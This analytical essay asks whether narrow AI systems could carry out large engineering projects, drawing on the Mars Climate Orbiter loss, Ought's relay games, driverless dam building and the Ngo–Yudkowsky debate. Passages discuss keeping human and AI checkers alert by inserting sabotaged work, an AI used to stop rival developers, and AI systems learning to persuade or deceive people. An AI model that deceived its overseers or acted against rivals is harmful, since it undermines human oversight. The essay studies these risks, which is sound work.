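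The sceptic replies that there is always something special about a building. There may be sensitive electronics next door, so the substation needs a metal cage in its walls to contain electromagnetic pulses. Heavy snow may call for a steep roof. Cooling pipes have to pass through somewhere, and the fuel plant blocks lorries from one side. The firm that supplied the cement last time has gone bankrupt. Bats live nearby, so the builders should avoid tools that produce a lot of ultrasound.

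Each of these is easy to deal with once somebody mentions it, but it is hard to recognize that it matters, because the relevant facts come from electronics, weather, traffic, commerce and wildlife. A system that knew only about substations would have no reason to ask about bats. The builder seems to need broad knowledge just to find out what its job is.

For ordinary buildings, this objection is weaker than it looks. Snow and lorries come up so often that engineers have written rules for them, and a narrow program can look up the snowfall for any address and choose a suitable roof. A planning authority can require a wildlife survey even if the builder knows nothing about bats. Once people had noticed each of these problems, they could put it on a checklist for later builders. A checklist for the first fusion reactor or the first factory on Mercury would lack the problems that people discover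 only through experience.

Specifications also change while people build. The sceptic points out that the people on a site talk to each other, try things and adjust the parts until they work together, because the written requirements were only roughly right. Suppose the builders of a prototype made some components that they turned out not to need and put them in a cupboard. They also used cable twice as thick as necessary, because the right grade was out of stock. A robot that watched every step and is told to build another will make the useless components again, put them in another cupboard and order the thick cable, unless it knows what each step was for.

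### What checking costs

The optimist would have people and other AI systems check every subtask. To keep the checkers alert, a program would add sabotaged work to the queue, much as airport screeners occasionally see a digitally inserted gun on their screens.

The sceptic doubts that this would save much labour, because a checker has to rule out every foolish plan, while someone doing the job only has to find one sensible plan. For example, a robot told to move a box across a laboratory could set off an explosive that throws everything across the room, including the box. A robot told to loosen a stuck bolt might lever against a vacuum chamber and bend the chamber until it leaks, or dissolve the bolt with a chemical whose residue later produces a toxic gas.

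On the example of the explosive, the optimist reasonably replied that a robot that learned by imitating people is unlikely to try anything no person in its training would have tried, and that practice in simulation would change its habits only slightly. The sceptic accepted that this adds a fair amount of safety. Absurd shortcuts are a danger mainly in systems that have searched freely for whatever scores best. Less absurd mistakes are still hard to catch, since a reviewer who reads "open vacuum valve 6" in a list of steps may not realise that opening it will fire a loose nut through the window.

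The work that people still have to do, such as checking, limits how much labour the robots can save. If people do a fraction *f* of the original work, labour falls by a factor of at most 1/*f*, even if the machines do the rest without any human help. The optimist initially claimed that labour would fall by a factor of at least 1,000, which means people could do no more than 0.1% of the original work. For a reactor that would have taken 5,000 person-years, that leaves at most five person-years for choosing the design, writing the specifications, reviewing the work and dealing with everything that goes wrong. The sceptic thought that choosing among the designs would alone take more than that.

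The optimist and the sceptic were closer by the end. The optimist expected very large savings only in work such as mining, farming and manufacturing, and perhaps in later reactors built to a proven design. On a first reactor, robots could still dig tunnels, pour concrete and put up handrails, but would probably reduce the total time by less than 90%. The sceptic accepted that such a system might become mostly competent if people corrected each failure, after it got perhaps the first ten jobs badly wrong. On either view, people would have much more to do on the first project of a kind than on the hundredth.

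### A factor of 4.45

Parts can also fail to fit together when the specification is clear. In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft built to study Martian weather, as it arrived at the planet. During the flight, the spacecraft used spinning wheels to hold its orientation. Sunlight pressing on its solar panel tended to turn it, so the wheels sped up to compensate. Small thrusters fired from time to time so that the wheels could slow down again, and each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used to work out where the spacecraft was.

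The written interface specification required pushes to be given in newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the software supplied them in pound-seconds. A force of one pound is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software read a push of 10 pound-seconds, or about 44.5 newton-seconds, as 10 newton-seconds. It therefore counted less than a quarter of every push.

The spacecraft drifted from its calculated path over the 286-day journey. NASA's investigation board estimated that the orbiter came within about 57 km of the surface, instead of the planned 226 km. The board also found that the thrusters had fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the spacecraft had a solar panel on only one side and sunlight turned it more readily. The link between the thrusters and the navigation would count as a weak tie in a nearly decomposable system. Each firing hardly affected the navigation,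 so it was natural to treat the two as almost separate, but the effects added up.

The loss of the Orbiter lends some support to the argument for a narrow builder, although it is usually cited to show that engineering needs people with a view of the whole. A simple program could have prevented the loss by storing the unit with every number and rejecting any calculation that mixed pounds with newtons. The people involved had general intelligence, and they missed the error for months. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, called it a "simple error" that JPL had failed to recognize and correct. In *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, Tom Gavin, to whom JPL's project managers reported, said that one error of this kind "should not have caused the loss", because the laboratory's checks should have caught it.

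However, a check on units catches only errors in units. The next fault at an interface might be a reversed axis or a clock set to the wrong time zone, and somebody has to think of a check for each. Engineers therefore test the whole system from end to end, which can reveal faults that nobody anticipated. In NASA's statement about the board's findings, Isbell and Savage list eight contributing causes, including the lack of a complete end-to-end test of the navigation software and a failure to consider the whole mission, including its operation after launch, as one system.

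A narrow program can run an end-to-end test and report that the numbers don't match, but explaining why is a different task. According to the board, the navigators found conflicting data during the flight but discussed it by email instead of using the formal procedure for reporting anomalies. Someone had to suspect that a small discrepancy in one team's figures came from a mistake in another team's software. A specialist that knew only about orbits could keep adjusting its estimate of the orbit forever without suspecting that software.

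Testing a new kind of factory end to end may mean building it. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Fukuyama argues that products have always come from a long process of trying a design, failing and changing it, and that no amount of superintelligence will be enough to simulate how material objects behave in the real world. The claim about simulation is too strong, because engineers rely on simulation all the time for familiar materials and shapes, but it is more plausible for new combinations of parts. If Fukuyama is right about those, a general intelligence would run into surprises too, and part of the advantage would go to whoever could afford the most prototypes. This helps the narrow builder a little, because it is best at repeating work at low cost, though somebody still has to work out why each prototype failed.

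Fukuyama makes a similar point about institutions. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that advanced AI could bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama answers that everyone knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay for it, workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object to having the streets dug up, and in some places armed gangs profit from selling water. A builder that works among people will keep meeting requirements like these, which don't appear in engineering drawings. It can satisfy them only if it, or someone working with it, understands people.

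### Ten minutes each

Human teams are a natural test of how much each person has to understand for their work to fit together. Many people who have worked in technology companies think each person has to understand a lot. A team of ten engineers can design a better device than any of them could alone, but they spend much of their time explaining things to each other, until they all understand large parts of the same problem. They need this overlap because the easiest way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change the software, and a problem with a chip may disappear when someone realises that the customer never needed the feature. If the ten engineers were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time, the project would probably collapse, because nobody would know enough to see such solutions.

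A town that uses software to design a bridge is in much the same position as a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve, and the lawyer knows contract law but not the business. An owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. Firms have had good reason for centuries to close this gap between knowing what is wanted and knowing how to provide it, but they still haven't found a general way to do so.

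Ought, a research organisation, tested a more extreme division of labour to see whether people could solve hard problems in small steps, with no one person working on a problem from start to finish. In its relay game, a group received a mathematical programming puzzle. The first player worked on it for five or ten minutes (as participants recall), wrote notes in a shared document and left. The next player had to continue from the notes.

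One puzzle proposed for the game is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes. As an example, the digits of 41,063,625, the cube of 345, can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 56,623,104 and 66,430,125. The person who proposed the game was fairly confident of solving the puzzle alone in five hours, but didn't expect to get far in ten minutes. Another researcher predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person. Fifty times five hours is 250 hours, or 1,500 turns of ten minutes.

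The groups found even the chosen puzzles hard to solve this way. Some players spent their whole turn reading a ten-page document that described everything their predecessors had tried but gave no clear next step. Players repeated each other's work. According to one participant, somebody would eventually ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. The game went better when a player inherited a well-defined job. In a puzzle about prime numbers, for example, one player had to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, and could do it in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

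A rough calculation suggests why the length of a turn matters so much. If each earlier turn adds one minute of reading, then with ten-minute turns the first player has ten minutes for new work, the second has nine, and the eleventh has none. The group can do 55 minutes of new work in total, however many players join. With 30-minute turns the total is 465 minutes, so tripling the length of a turn allows more than eight times as much work. The million-step experiment avoided this limit because the reading never got longer, but the notes on an engineering project usually do.

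An organiser of the relay games drew few conclusions from them, because the trouble could have come from the puzzles, the players or the software, and the games tested only a few ways of dividing the work. The organiser did advise hiding details the next player doesn't need and deciding in advance what each piece of work should return to whoever asked for it, which in effect means designing the interfaces first. The games are decent evidence that strangers can't improvise a good division of the work in ten-minute turns, but weak evidence about what a carefully designed system could do.

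### The case for dividing anyway

The best reply to this pessimism is that people often divide intellectual work successfully. Jonathan Paulson makes this point in response to johnswentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), which is sceptical about delegating research to machines. He says that no single person could design an iPhone or an airliner, yet companies produce both. Companies would be unlikely to keep hiring if dividing the work didn't pay.

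Sceptics accept that many tasks divide well, including all production-line work and making most goods that firms trade in competitive markets. But they think some tasks don't, and a project can fail because of a single piece that can't be divided. This is a serious problem if every worker must be narrow, but less of one if the project can give those pieces to a few experienced engineers, as companies do. Because those engineers have general intelligence, the companies' success is weak evidence about narrow systems.

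Machines might also coordinate better than people. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, whereas developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to a million copies of a system. The copies wouldn't compete for promotion or hide their mistakes to protect a career. But office politics may not be the main problem. Small companies in which nearly everyone wants the project to succeed still have trouble coordinating once they reach about twenty people. This is mainly because it is hard to know what others need and which piece of work caused a failure.

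Some of that information can be expressed as a single number, such as a price. During the pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that a person brought home. Each person could then decide alone whether an outing was worth the charge, and the arguments mostly stopped. Narrow systems on a building site could bid for a crane in the same way, and neither the concrete system nor the steel system would need to understand the other's work. Prices are probably the best example of coordination that needs little intelligence from the participants. But they cover only the effects that someone has thought to measure, so a pump's vibration would be left out until the floor started to shake.

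Mistakes can also reach the top when reports pass up through many layers. A coordinator who receives summaries from a thousand specialists can't read all the work behind them and has to choose which ones to send on. The most convincing summaries will get furthest, and these aren't always correct. One specialist's mistaken claim that the whole project has a fatal flaw might reach the top because the coordinators at every layer found it too alarming to ignore. This could happen even if every specialist and coordinator were doing their best. Physical tests help, since the result of a load test on a beam doesn't depend on how persuasive anyone was.

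### Machines without drivers

The Naruse Dam in northern Japan is a better guide to present practice than any puzzle. Ohi, Ogura and Matsumoto (2025), in *Construction Example of Japan's Largest Trapezoidal CSG Dam*, describe it as the first of its kind to exceed 100 metres. CSG stands for cemented sand and gravel, which machines spread and compact in layers. Heavy snow means the builders can place material only from mid-April to mid-November, so they have a strong reason to work through the night.

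The contractor, Kajima, uses driverless machines for much of this. Older remote-controlled machines, such as those that clear up after disasters, need one operator each. With Kajima's *A4CSEL* (2023), one operator instructs several machines from a computer or tablet, and they then work on their own. Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture's *A4CSEL* presents this as an answer to Japan's shortage of experienced construction workers. According to BTW Media's *Unmanned wonders*, three programmers in an office 400 km away control 20 machines, and in the busiest part of the season the schedule allows 70 hours of continuous construction, apart from refuelling stops.

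The dam strongly supports the claim that size comes from repetition, since the machines are narrow and the dam is enormous. But the case is about as favourable as one could find, because the material is uniform, each layer is much like the last, and there is no traffic or public to avoid. People designed the dam and planned the work, and skilled engineers watch the machines and handle whatever the machines can't. The figure of three programmers covers only the control room and leaves out whoever refuels and maintains the machines and whoever surveys the ground.

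Another large Japanese builder, Obayashi, divided the work in a similar way on a dam in Mie Prefecture. Robotics and Automation News (2020) reported that almost every stage would involve some automation and that the cranes were fully automatic. Workers still oversaw the cranes for safety, and others monitored the concrete-pouring machines and checked the results.

Tesla is a well-known case of a company that tried to leave people out too early. In April 2018, as the company struggled to make enough Model 3s, Elon Musk wrote that excessive automation had been a mistake. He later described a robot that laid fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. Robots are bad at picking up fluff, and the machine often stopped the line. Eventually somebody asked what the mats were for and was told that they reduced noise. When the company compared cars with and without them, it found no difference and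 removed the mats. A better robot would have placed the mats more reliably, but people who knew about noise and customers as well as robots were free to conclude that the task was unnecessary.

### How the leftover work grows

In each of these cases, there are enough people to handle the exceptions. Whether that would still be true on a vast project depends on how the number of exceptions grows. If every machine needs the same amount of human attention, the staff has to grow in proportion to the number of machines, like the astronauts in a self-replicating factory. At Naruse's ratio of three people to 20 machines, a million machines would need 150,000 people, a large workforce but one that a big country could easily supply, and a billion machines would need 150 million.

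That is too pessimistic if solutions can spread. When an engineer works out why one machine keeps stalling on wet gravel, every other machine can receive the correction the same day. People would then have to deal only with new kinds of problem, which should become rarer as the work goes on. If, for illustration, four times as many machines run into only twice as many new kinds of problem, the number of people needed grows with the square root of the number of machines.

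| Machines | People, if attention per machine stays the same | People, if only new kinds of problem need them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 million | 150,000 | about 670 |
| 1 billion | 150 million | about 21,000 |

If the second pattern holds, a human workforce the size of one big company's could supply the general intelligence for a very large industry on Earth. People still couldn't supply enough for the most extreme plans. The self-replicating factories that would together outweigh Mercury number about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, and even if a whole factory needed no more attention than one machine, the same rule would call for about 1.4 billion people. The pace of growth would be a problem long before that, because if the number of machines doubled every year, the staff would have to grow by 41% a year, and it takes several years to train an engineer.

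The favourable pattern depends on two conditions that are easy to lose. First, the machines have to stay in surroundings like those where people solved the earlier problems. A factory that digs from Mercury's crust into its iron core would meet many new problems at once, and the growth rule would start again from something like the first row of the table. Second, once someone has diagnosed a fault, the repair has to be simple enough for another machine to do, because a software fix can be copied to a million machines but bearings have to be replaced one machine at a time. Swapping modules, as the optimist about fusion suggested, would take care of much of this repair work, but not of faults in the way two modules affect each other.

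Above all, a machine has to know when to ask for help. It has to ask often enough that it doesn't cover its mistakes with the next layer of gravel, without using up its supervisors' time. People can't help with a problem they don't know about, and the Orbiter's software raised no alarm for nine months because every number in the file looked reasonable. The optimist's idea of comparing predictions with camera images would catch a dropped part or a jammed door, but it would miss a radiation leak, which cameras don't show, and any mistake that the predicting system shared with the robot.

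The third premise is therefore plausible for large projects that repeat a proven design in familiar surroundings, with people close enough to handle anything new. It is doubtful for first-of-a-kind projects, and it looks false for a builder that keeps doubling while it moves into places where nobody has worked. Such a builder would need more general intelligence than people could provide. Its owners could accept slower growth or use a machine that understands gravel, bearings, suppliers and wildlife well enough to diagnose problems and coordinate the work.

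## Whether skill at engineering stays narrow

A machine that could diagnose faults and coordinate a vast project by itself would know much besides engineering. The fourth premise of the argument for a narrow builder is that a system could become a superb designer without learning about anything else. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this question in two long text chats, with Nate Soares as moderator.

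They came to engineering by an unusual route. Yudkowsky expected that once one group could build a dangerously powerful AI, others would follow within months or a few years, so the first group would have to use its AI to stop them. He was looking for the least dangerous task that would be enough. His example was designing nanosystems, machines on the scale of molecules. He thought this lethally dangerous, but less so than having an AI write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. The ranking makes sense only if a system can do one of these jobs without thinking much about the others, so even Yudkowsky accepts some separation between them. (He also asked people not to call anything in the dialogue his main argument, since he chose his replies to suit Ngo's questions.)

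### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky described hard problems as searches for an action *x* whose result, *r*(*x*), gets a high score, *s*(*r*(*x*)). When a town wants a footbridge, *x* might be the depth of the beams, *r*(*x*) the resulting sag and clearance, and *s* a score that favours a stiff bridge with plenty of room for floodwater. When it wants a permit for the bridge, *x* might be a letter to the planning committee, *r*(*x*) the committee's vote, and *s* the number of votes in favour. The two searches have the same form. Drexler put circuit design and strategic planning on one continuum for much the same reason. Yudkowsky goes further, concluding that a system good enough at very hard engineering would by default be close to one that could also do the second kind of search.

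He illustrates this with cars. It would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well and isn't already close to driving blue ones. The patterns it learns for driving red cars also work for blue cars, so nobody has to train it on blue ones. It would still have the ability to drive blue cars if developers trained it to refuse, or if it drove only red cars for years.

The car-colour analogy assumes that the differences between engineering and persuasion matter as little as a car's colour matters to driving it. Yudkowsky's evidence is that people can design cars even though the human brain, which has a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex, has no "Car Design Cortex". Similarly, brains that evolved to chip handaxes could also design reactors.

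He also suggested why training might produce general methods even when nobody asks for them. A difficult task contains many subproblems, and an easy way to solve them all is to learn patterns that overlap and support each other. Suppose, for illustration, that learning a separate solution takes 1 unit of training for each kind of subproblem, while a general method takes 50 units to acquire and then 0.1 for each kind. With 10 kinds, separate solutions take 10 units and the general method takes 51. With 1,000 kinds, separate solutions take 1,000 units and the general method takes 150. The general method starts to take less training at about 56 kinds. If real training works at all like this, an AI can learn easy engineering through narrow skills, but learning very hard engineering tends to produce more general ones.

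An AI could stay a narrow builder only if *r*, its knowledge of what follows from what, also stayed narrow. Much the same search may work for designing beams and persuading committees, but the two tasks require different knowledge. A system that can predict only how beams bend could search indefinitely without finding a persuasive letter. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a system could master very hard engineering while its knowledge and methods stayed that limited.

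### What training leaves out

Ngo agreed with more of this than the dialogue suggests. In a 2022 podcast interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he accepted that there is something fundamentally dangerous about intelligence. A capable system has to break goals into smaller ones and find ways to achieve them, and as it gets better at this, making an exception for people becomes less and less natural. But he questions how closely the various abilities go together in systems that are only somewhat better than humans.

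In the dialogue, Ngo argued that a system acquires the abilities its training rewards. If developers train it mainly to predict, it may understand the world better than people do but still lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. He offered OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as some evidence, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was mostly a vast number of shallow, memorised patterns, and that such systems would probably not become generally intelligent just by growing larger.

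Ngo also thought that people are a misleading guide to AI, because evolution had unusual reasons to make them both general and ambitious. Human ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment, and their social lives rewarded the pursuit of power. Children also have to relearn nearly everything their parents knew, because genes carry so little of it, and this favours brains that can learn new tasks. Critics reply that most human DNA seems to do nothing, so there should be room for it to carry more. A neural network trained only on mathematics faces none of these pressures. Ngo expected AI systems to have a different comparative advantage from humans. People are good at expanding into new territory, gathering resources and fighting, but had little practice at mathematics or economics until recently. AI might therefore overtake them at research well before it overtakes them at seizing power.

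Ngo's most specific suggestion was that an AI trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days might be very good at finding patterns in the data, but would forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory. It might also not know that it was an AI or that anyone was training it. Ngo thought it would be hard for a system to learn to model itself by accident.

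Yudkowsky agreed that a short attention span would reduce the danger, but doubted that the span would stay short. He recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten, though a factor of a hundred would have surprised him a little. In practice, a short attention span lasts only while developers have no reason to lengthen it, and an engineering project that takes years would give them a strong reason to do so.

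Each man also thought the other's intuitions were biased. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two tasks have in common will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo said that people who don't know how abilities work will lump them together. Yudkowsky conceded Ngo's point, saying that anyone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or the parts of the brain behind them, would probably assume that whatever could see could also hear. The two biases point in opposite directions, and neither man had a way to measure which was larger.

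Ngo suggested that developers of an AI that designs nanosystems could compare how much its training score would improve if it started to model people with how much it would improve if it got better at nanosystems. If modelling people added almost nothing, training would do little to reinforce it. Yudkowsky answered that humans didn't get nuclear power by being rewarded for building nuclear power plants. He is right that abilities can arise as by-products, but Ngo's comparison still has some use, because a designer trained on equations and shapes picks up fewer abilities involving people this way than one trained on the internet.

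Ngo's position also differs from the fourth premise. Rohin Shah summarised the dialogue as a debate about narrow AI, but Ngo objected to the term in a published email exchange with Shah and Yudkowsky. He had in mind every system short of the intelligence and agency needed to destroy the world, including general ones that only answer questions. So if Ngo is right, an AI that is very good at engineering might be safe because it is less agentic than a person, but it might still understand committees and telephones perfectly well.

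### Theorems, experiments and nanomachines

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement on mathematics. Ngo suggested that an AI could learn to prove theorems far better than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. But he allowed that a shallow system might prove something a little beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. It would memorise a huge number of proof patterns by playing against itself, and make up for its shallowness with broad memory and deep search. A separate program that couldn't reflect on itself could direct the search, as in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out. He would have made this approach a priority at once if a theorem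 alone could have saved the world.

A proof is unusually safe for an AI to produce because a simple program can check it, and the AI never has to consider anything physical to find it. Science has neither advantage, because people have to understand and judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. If it also designs experiments, it is choosing actions for their effects, since a good experiment has an outcome that distinguishes between two hypotheses. Yudkowsky accepted a middle case, in which an AI only studies data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran. He thought this might be more dangerous than mathematics and less dangerous than active science.

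Designing nanosystems has none of these safeguards. The machines have to work in an open world full of complicated details, and no short proof establishes that they will. In a later conversation with Shah and others, Yudkowsky added that such a design might involve megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check. But an AI could in principle design nanosystems without learning what deceives a human, which is presumably why he ranked the task below detailed modelling of psychology.

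Yudkowsky then asked whether a superhuman AI could design nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised learning abilities and no general one. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He observed that animals never evolved many abilities that would have helped them, such as smelting iron for their claws, which suggests that specialised instincts are limited. But he added that no animal plays chess and computers play it superbly, so what animals can't do is a poor guide to what narrow machines can't do. Ngo added that wheels are very hard for evolution but easy for engineers, and that people could fill similar gaps for a limited AI, which is help that evolution never had.

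Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from working out how proteins fold, and Yudkowsky said the answer could be decisive for him. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, and it was clearly not a general intelligence. Yudkowsky said that if designing molecular machines takes the same kind of thinking, a successor to AlphaFold might design them just as safely. He didn't believe this, but he listed it among the more plausible ways humanity might get lucky. He also admitted that he could not have predicted that such a narrow system would solve protein folding.

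### A thousand pieces or a few methods

Yudkowsky had argued over a related question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. The two disagreed mainly about whether one small team's AI could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. The answer depends partly on whether competence needs thousands of separate pieces. If it does, no team is likely to find them all first, and skill in one field should bring little skill in another.

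Hanson argued from the history of innovation, which usually consists of a few good ideas and a lot of detail. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people make better computers, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The tools were extraordinary but didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought the tools still lacked thousands of small insights that only a large community of users and builders could supply. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his follow-up to the live debate, he added that most AI researchers work on small insights, and that universities discourage the large team projects needed to combine many of them.

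The two also drew different lessons from programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. His Eurisko could modify itself but soon stopped improving. Lenat thought it didn't know enough, so he began Cyc, an enormous database of facts about the world. Hanson agreed with his diagnosis. Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that Cyc had been growing for many years and still didn't seem to work even as well as Eurisko. Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the predictions in the debate, sides with Yudkowsky that Cyc was unpromising and lists this among the results few readers would now dispute.

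By 2021, Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he had expected. GPT-3 had a simpler design and could do more kinds of things than he had imagined. As he remembered it, Hanson had expected developers to train systems separately for many domains.

I think two questions got mixed up here, and it helps to separate them.

Many small improvements can still produce one general system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which sounds like Hanson's view of innovation. But those improvements went into one model that could do many jobs, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view of competence. The fourth premise depends on what the finished system can do, so even if Hanson is right about how progress happens, that may not make a narrow builder much more plausible.

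### Narrow systems that work

Specialised systems have nevertheless done remarkable work. In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence, compares it with related sequences and predicts the protein's shape. It can't converse, and more training on protein folding wouldn't give it that ability.

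Narrow systems can design proteins as well as make predictions about them. In 2023, Watson, Juergens and colleagues described RFdiffusion, which starts from a random cloud of atoms and refines it step by step into a new protein. They used it to design proteins that would stick to five targets, and tested fewer than a hundred designs for each. About 19% of the designs worked in the laboratory, roughly a hundred times the success rate of their earlier method. People chose the targets and ran the tests, so RFdiffusion did one difficult step in a project that biologists understood as a whole.

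An older case, closer to ordinary engineering, is an antenna that Hornby and colleagues designed with an evolutionary algorithm for three small satellites NASA launched in 2006. The program generated designs made of bent wire, simulated how each would transmit, kept the best and varied them. The winning design looked like a bent paper clip. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, a pair of the evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional design.

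The antenna program is a good test of Yudkowsky's description because it does what he says is dangerous. It searches for an *x* with a high *s*(*r*(*x*)), where *x* is a bent wire, *r* is a simulation of radio waves and *s* is a score for the signal. Yet it is harmless, because people wrote *r* to cover only wires, and no amount of extra computing power would make the program include the engineers in its simulation. This settles the weaker form of the fourth premise, since narrow systems for some kinds of engineering exist and can beat human designers.

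But all three systems had help that a builder in unfamiliar surroundings would lack. AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. The antenna program had an accurate simulator and a score that covered nearly everything its users wanted. Where there is no data, simulator or clear score, someone has to work out what to measure and what to aim for, and that part of an engineer's job requires broad skills.

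### General models take up the same work

Mathematics has since provided a fairly direct comparison. In 2024, DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof was close to the shallow mathematician Yudkowsky had allowed for, with extensive practice at formal proofs and a powerful search. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

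A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. OpenAI reported the same score for a general model of its own. The comparison is imperfect because the problems differed and Google had given its model extra training in mathematics. Even so, narrow systems led in this field for only about a year.

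The evidence from mechanical design is thinner and more mixed. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, connected language models to a rocket simulator and asked them to design one rocket to reach a chosen altitude and another to land at a chosen spot. The leading general models of the time showed considerable knowledge of rockets, but they made poor use of the simulator's results, and their designs stopped improving before they matched those of human experts. Simonds then trained a much smaller, seven-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for good designs, and it outperformed the larger models and the experts.

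Practice in the domain therefore mattered more than size, as Ngo would have expected. However, the small model was a language model that had learned from ordinary text before it practised on rockets, so it still had broad knowledge despite its specialised skill. The comparison also used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well later general models would use a simulator.

Language models can also be used to test whether training in one skill improves others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much at other things. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at other tasks, while copies trained by reinforcement,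 in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for right answers, kept their general abilities and improved in other areas too.

This result partly supports each side. Practice at one subject can leave a model's other abilities unchanged or even damage them, so the red-car argument doesn't hold for every kind of training. But reinforcement learning resembles the search that Yudkowsky described more closely than imitation does, and its gains spread further. The experiment can't show whether an AI that designs antennas would learn to persuade, because the model already knew about people and the other tasks were mostly questions and exercises in text.

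### Practice without a source of problems

The most recent argument that skills are separate comes from Reed (2026), who doubts the common view that AI systems will quickly become better than people at everything once they can do AI research. Reed's title, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests without becoming equally good at the work the tests are meant to measure.

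Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. As evidence, he cites Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that developers would pay for so many separate fixes if training spread easily from one skill to another.

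The practice needs data, and Reed thinks the right kind doesn't exist for most jobs. Code is an exception, because a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions of the work and advice about it. He compares this with training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning wouldn't solve the problem, because a system can't learn from data nobody has recorded. There is plenty of writing about drones, for example, but Reed doubts that any AI company has good data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

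Reed also doesn't think simulation can always fill the gap. An AI researcher that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is any good. Even in programming, according to Reed, maintainers of real projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, customers may not know what they would pay for a product until someone offers it to them. Reed concludes that broad ability will have to come from deploying AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

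Reed argues from examples rather than an experiment, and he admits that he may be wrong about reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues' results are some evidence that he is too pessimistic about how far the skills it teaches spread. His argument is also weaker for parts of engineering than for business or politics, since a designer can use a simulator to find out how far a beam will sag, without needing feedback from customers. It is stronger for the surprises on a building site, such as bankrupt suppliers and bats.

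If Reed is right, the fourth premise gains some support, because an AI could become excellent at writing AI code or designing beams and remain mediocre at handling people. But Reed also suggests that AI companies may take over one industry after another to collect the data they need. If they train the same model on data from construction, sales and negotiation, it will end up with all of these skills. That model would be a general system even though it acquired the skills separately, as Hanson might have predicted.

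### Possible, but not first or cheapest

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more about which AI people would build first than about which they could build. Yudkowsky repeatedly corrected summaries that said he thought narrow AI designers were impossible. He said someone could in principle build a system that drives red cars and can't drive blue ones, but the first good red-car driver that training finds will probably be able to drive both. He expected developers to have little time for a more careful design before somebody else built something dangerous.

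AlphaFold 2 and the antenna program show that narrow engineering systems are possible, at least where data or simulators are good. They are poor evidence that narrow systems will be the first to do all of an engineer's job. Nobody has built a collection of narrow systems that can design a factory from start to finish, and language models with broad knowledge now write the code, propose the parts and explain the results.

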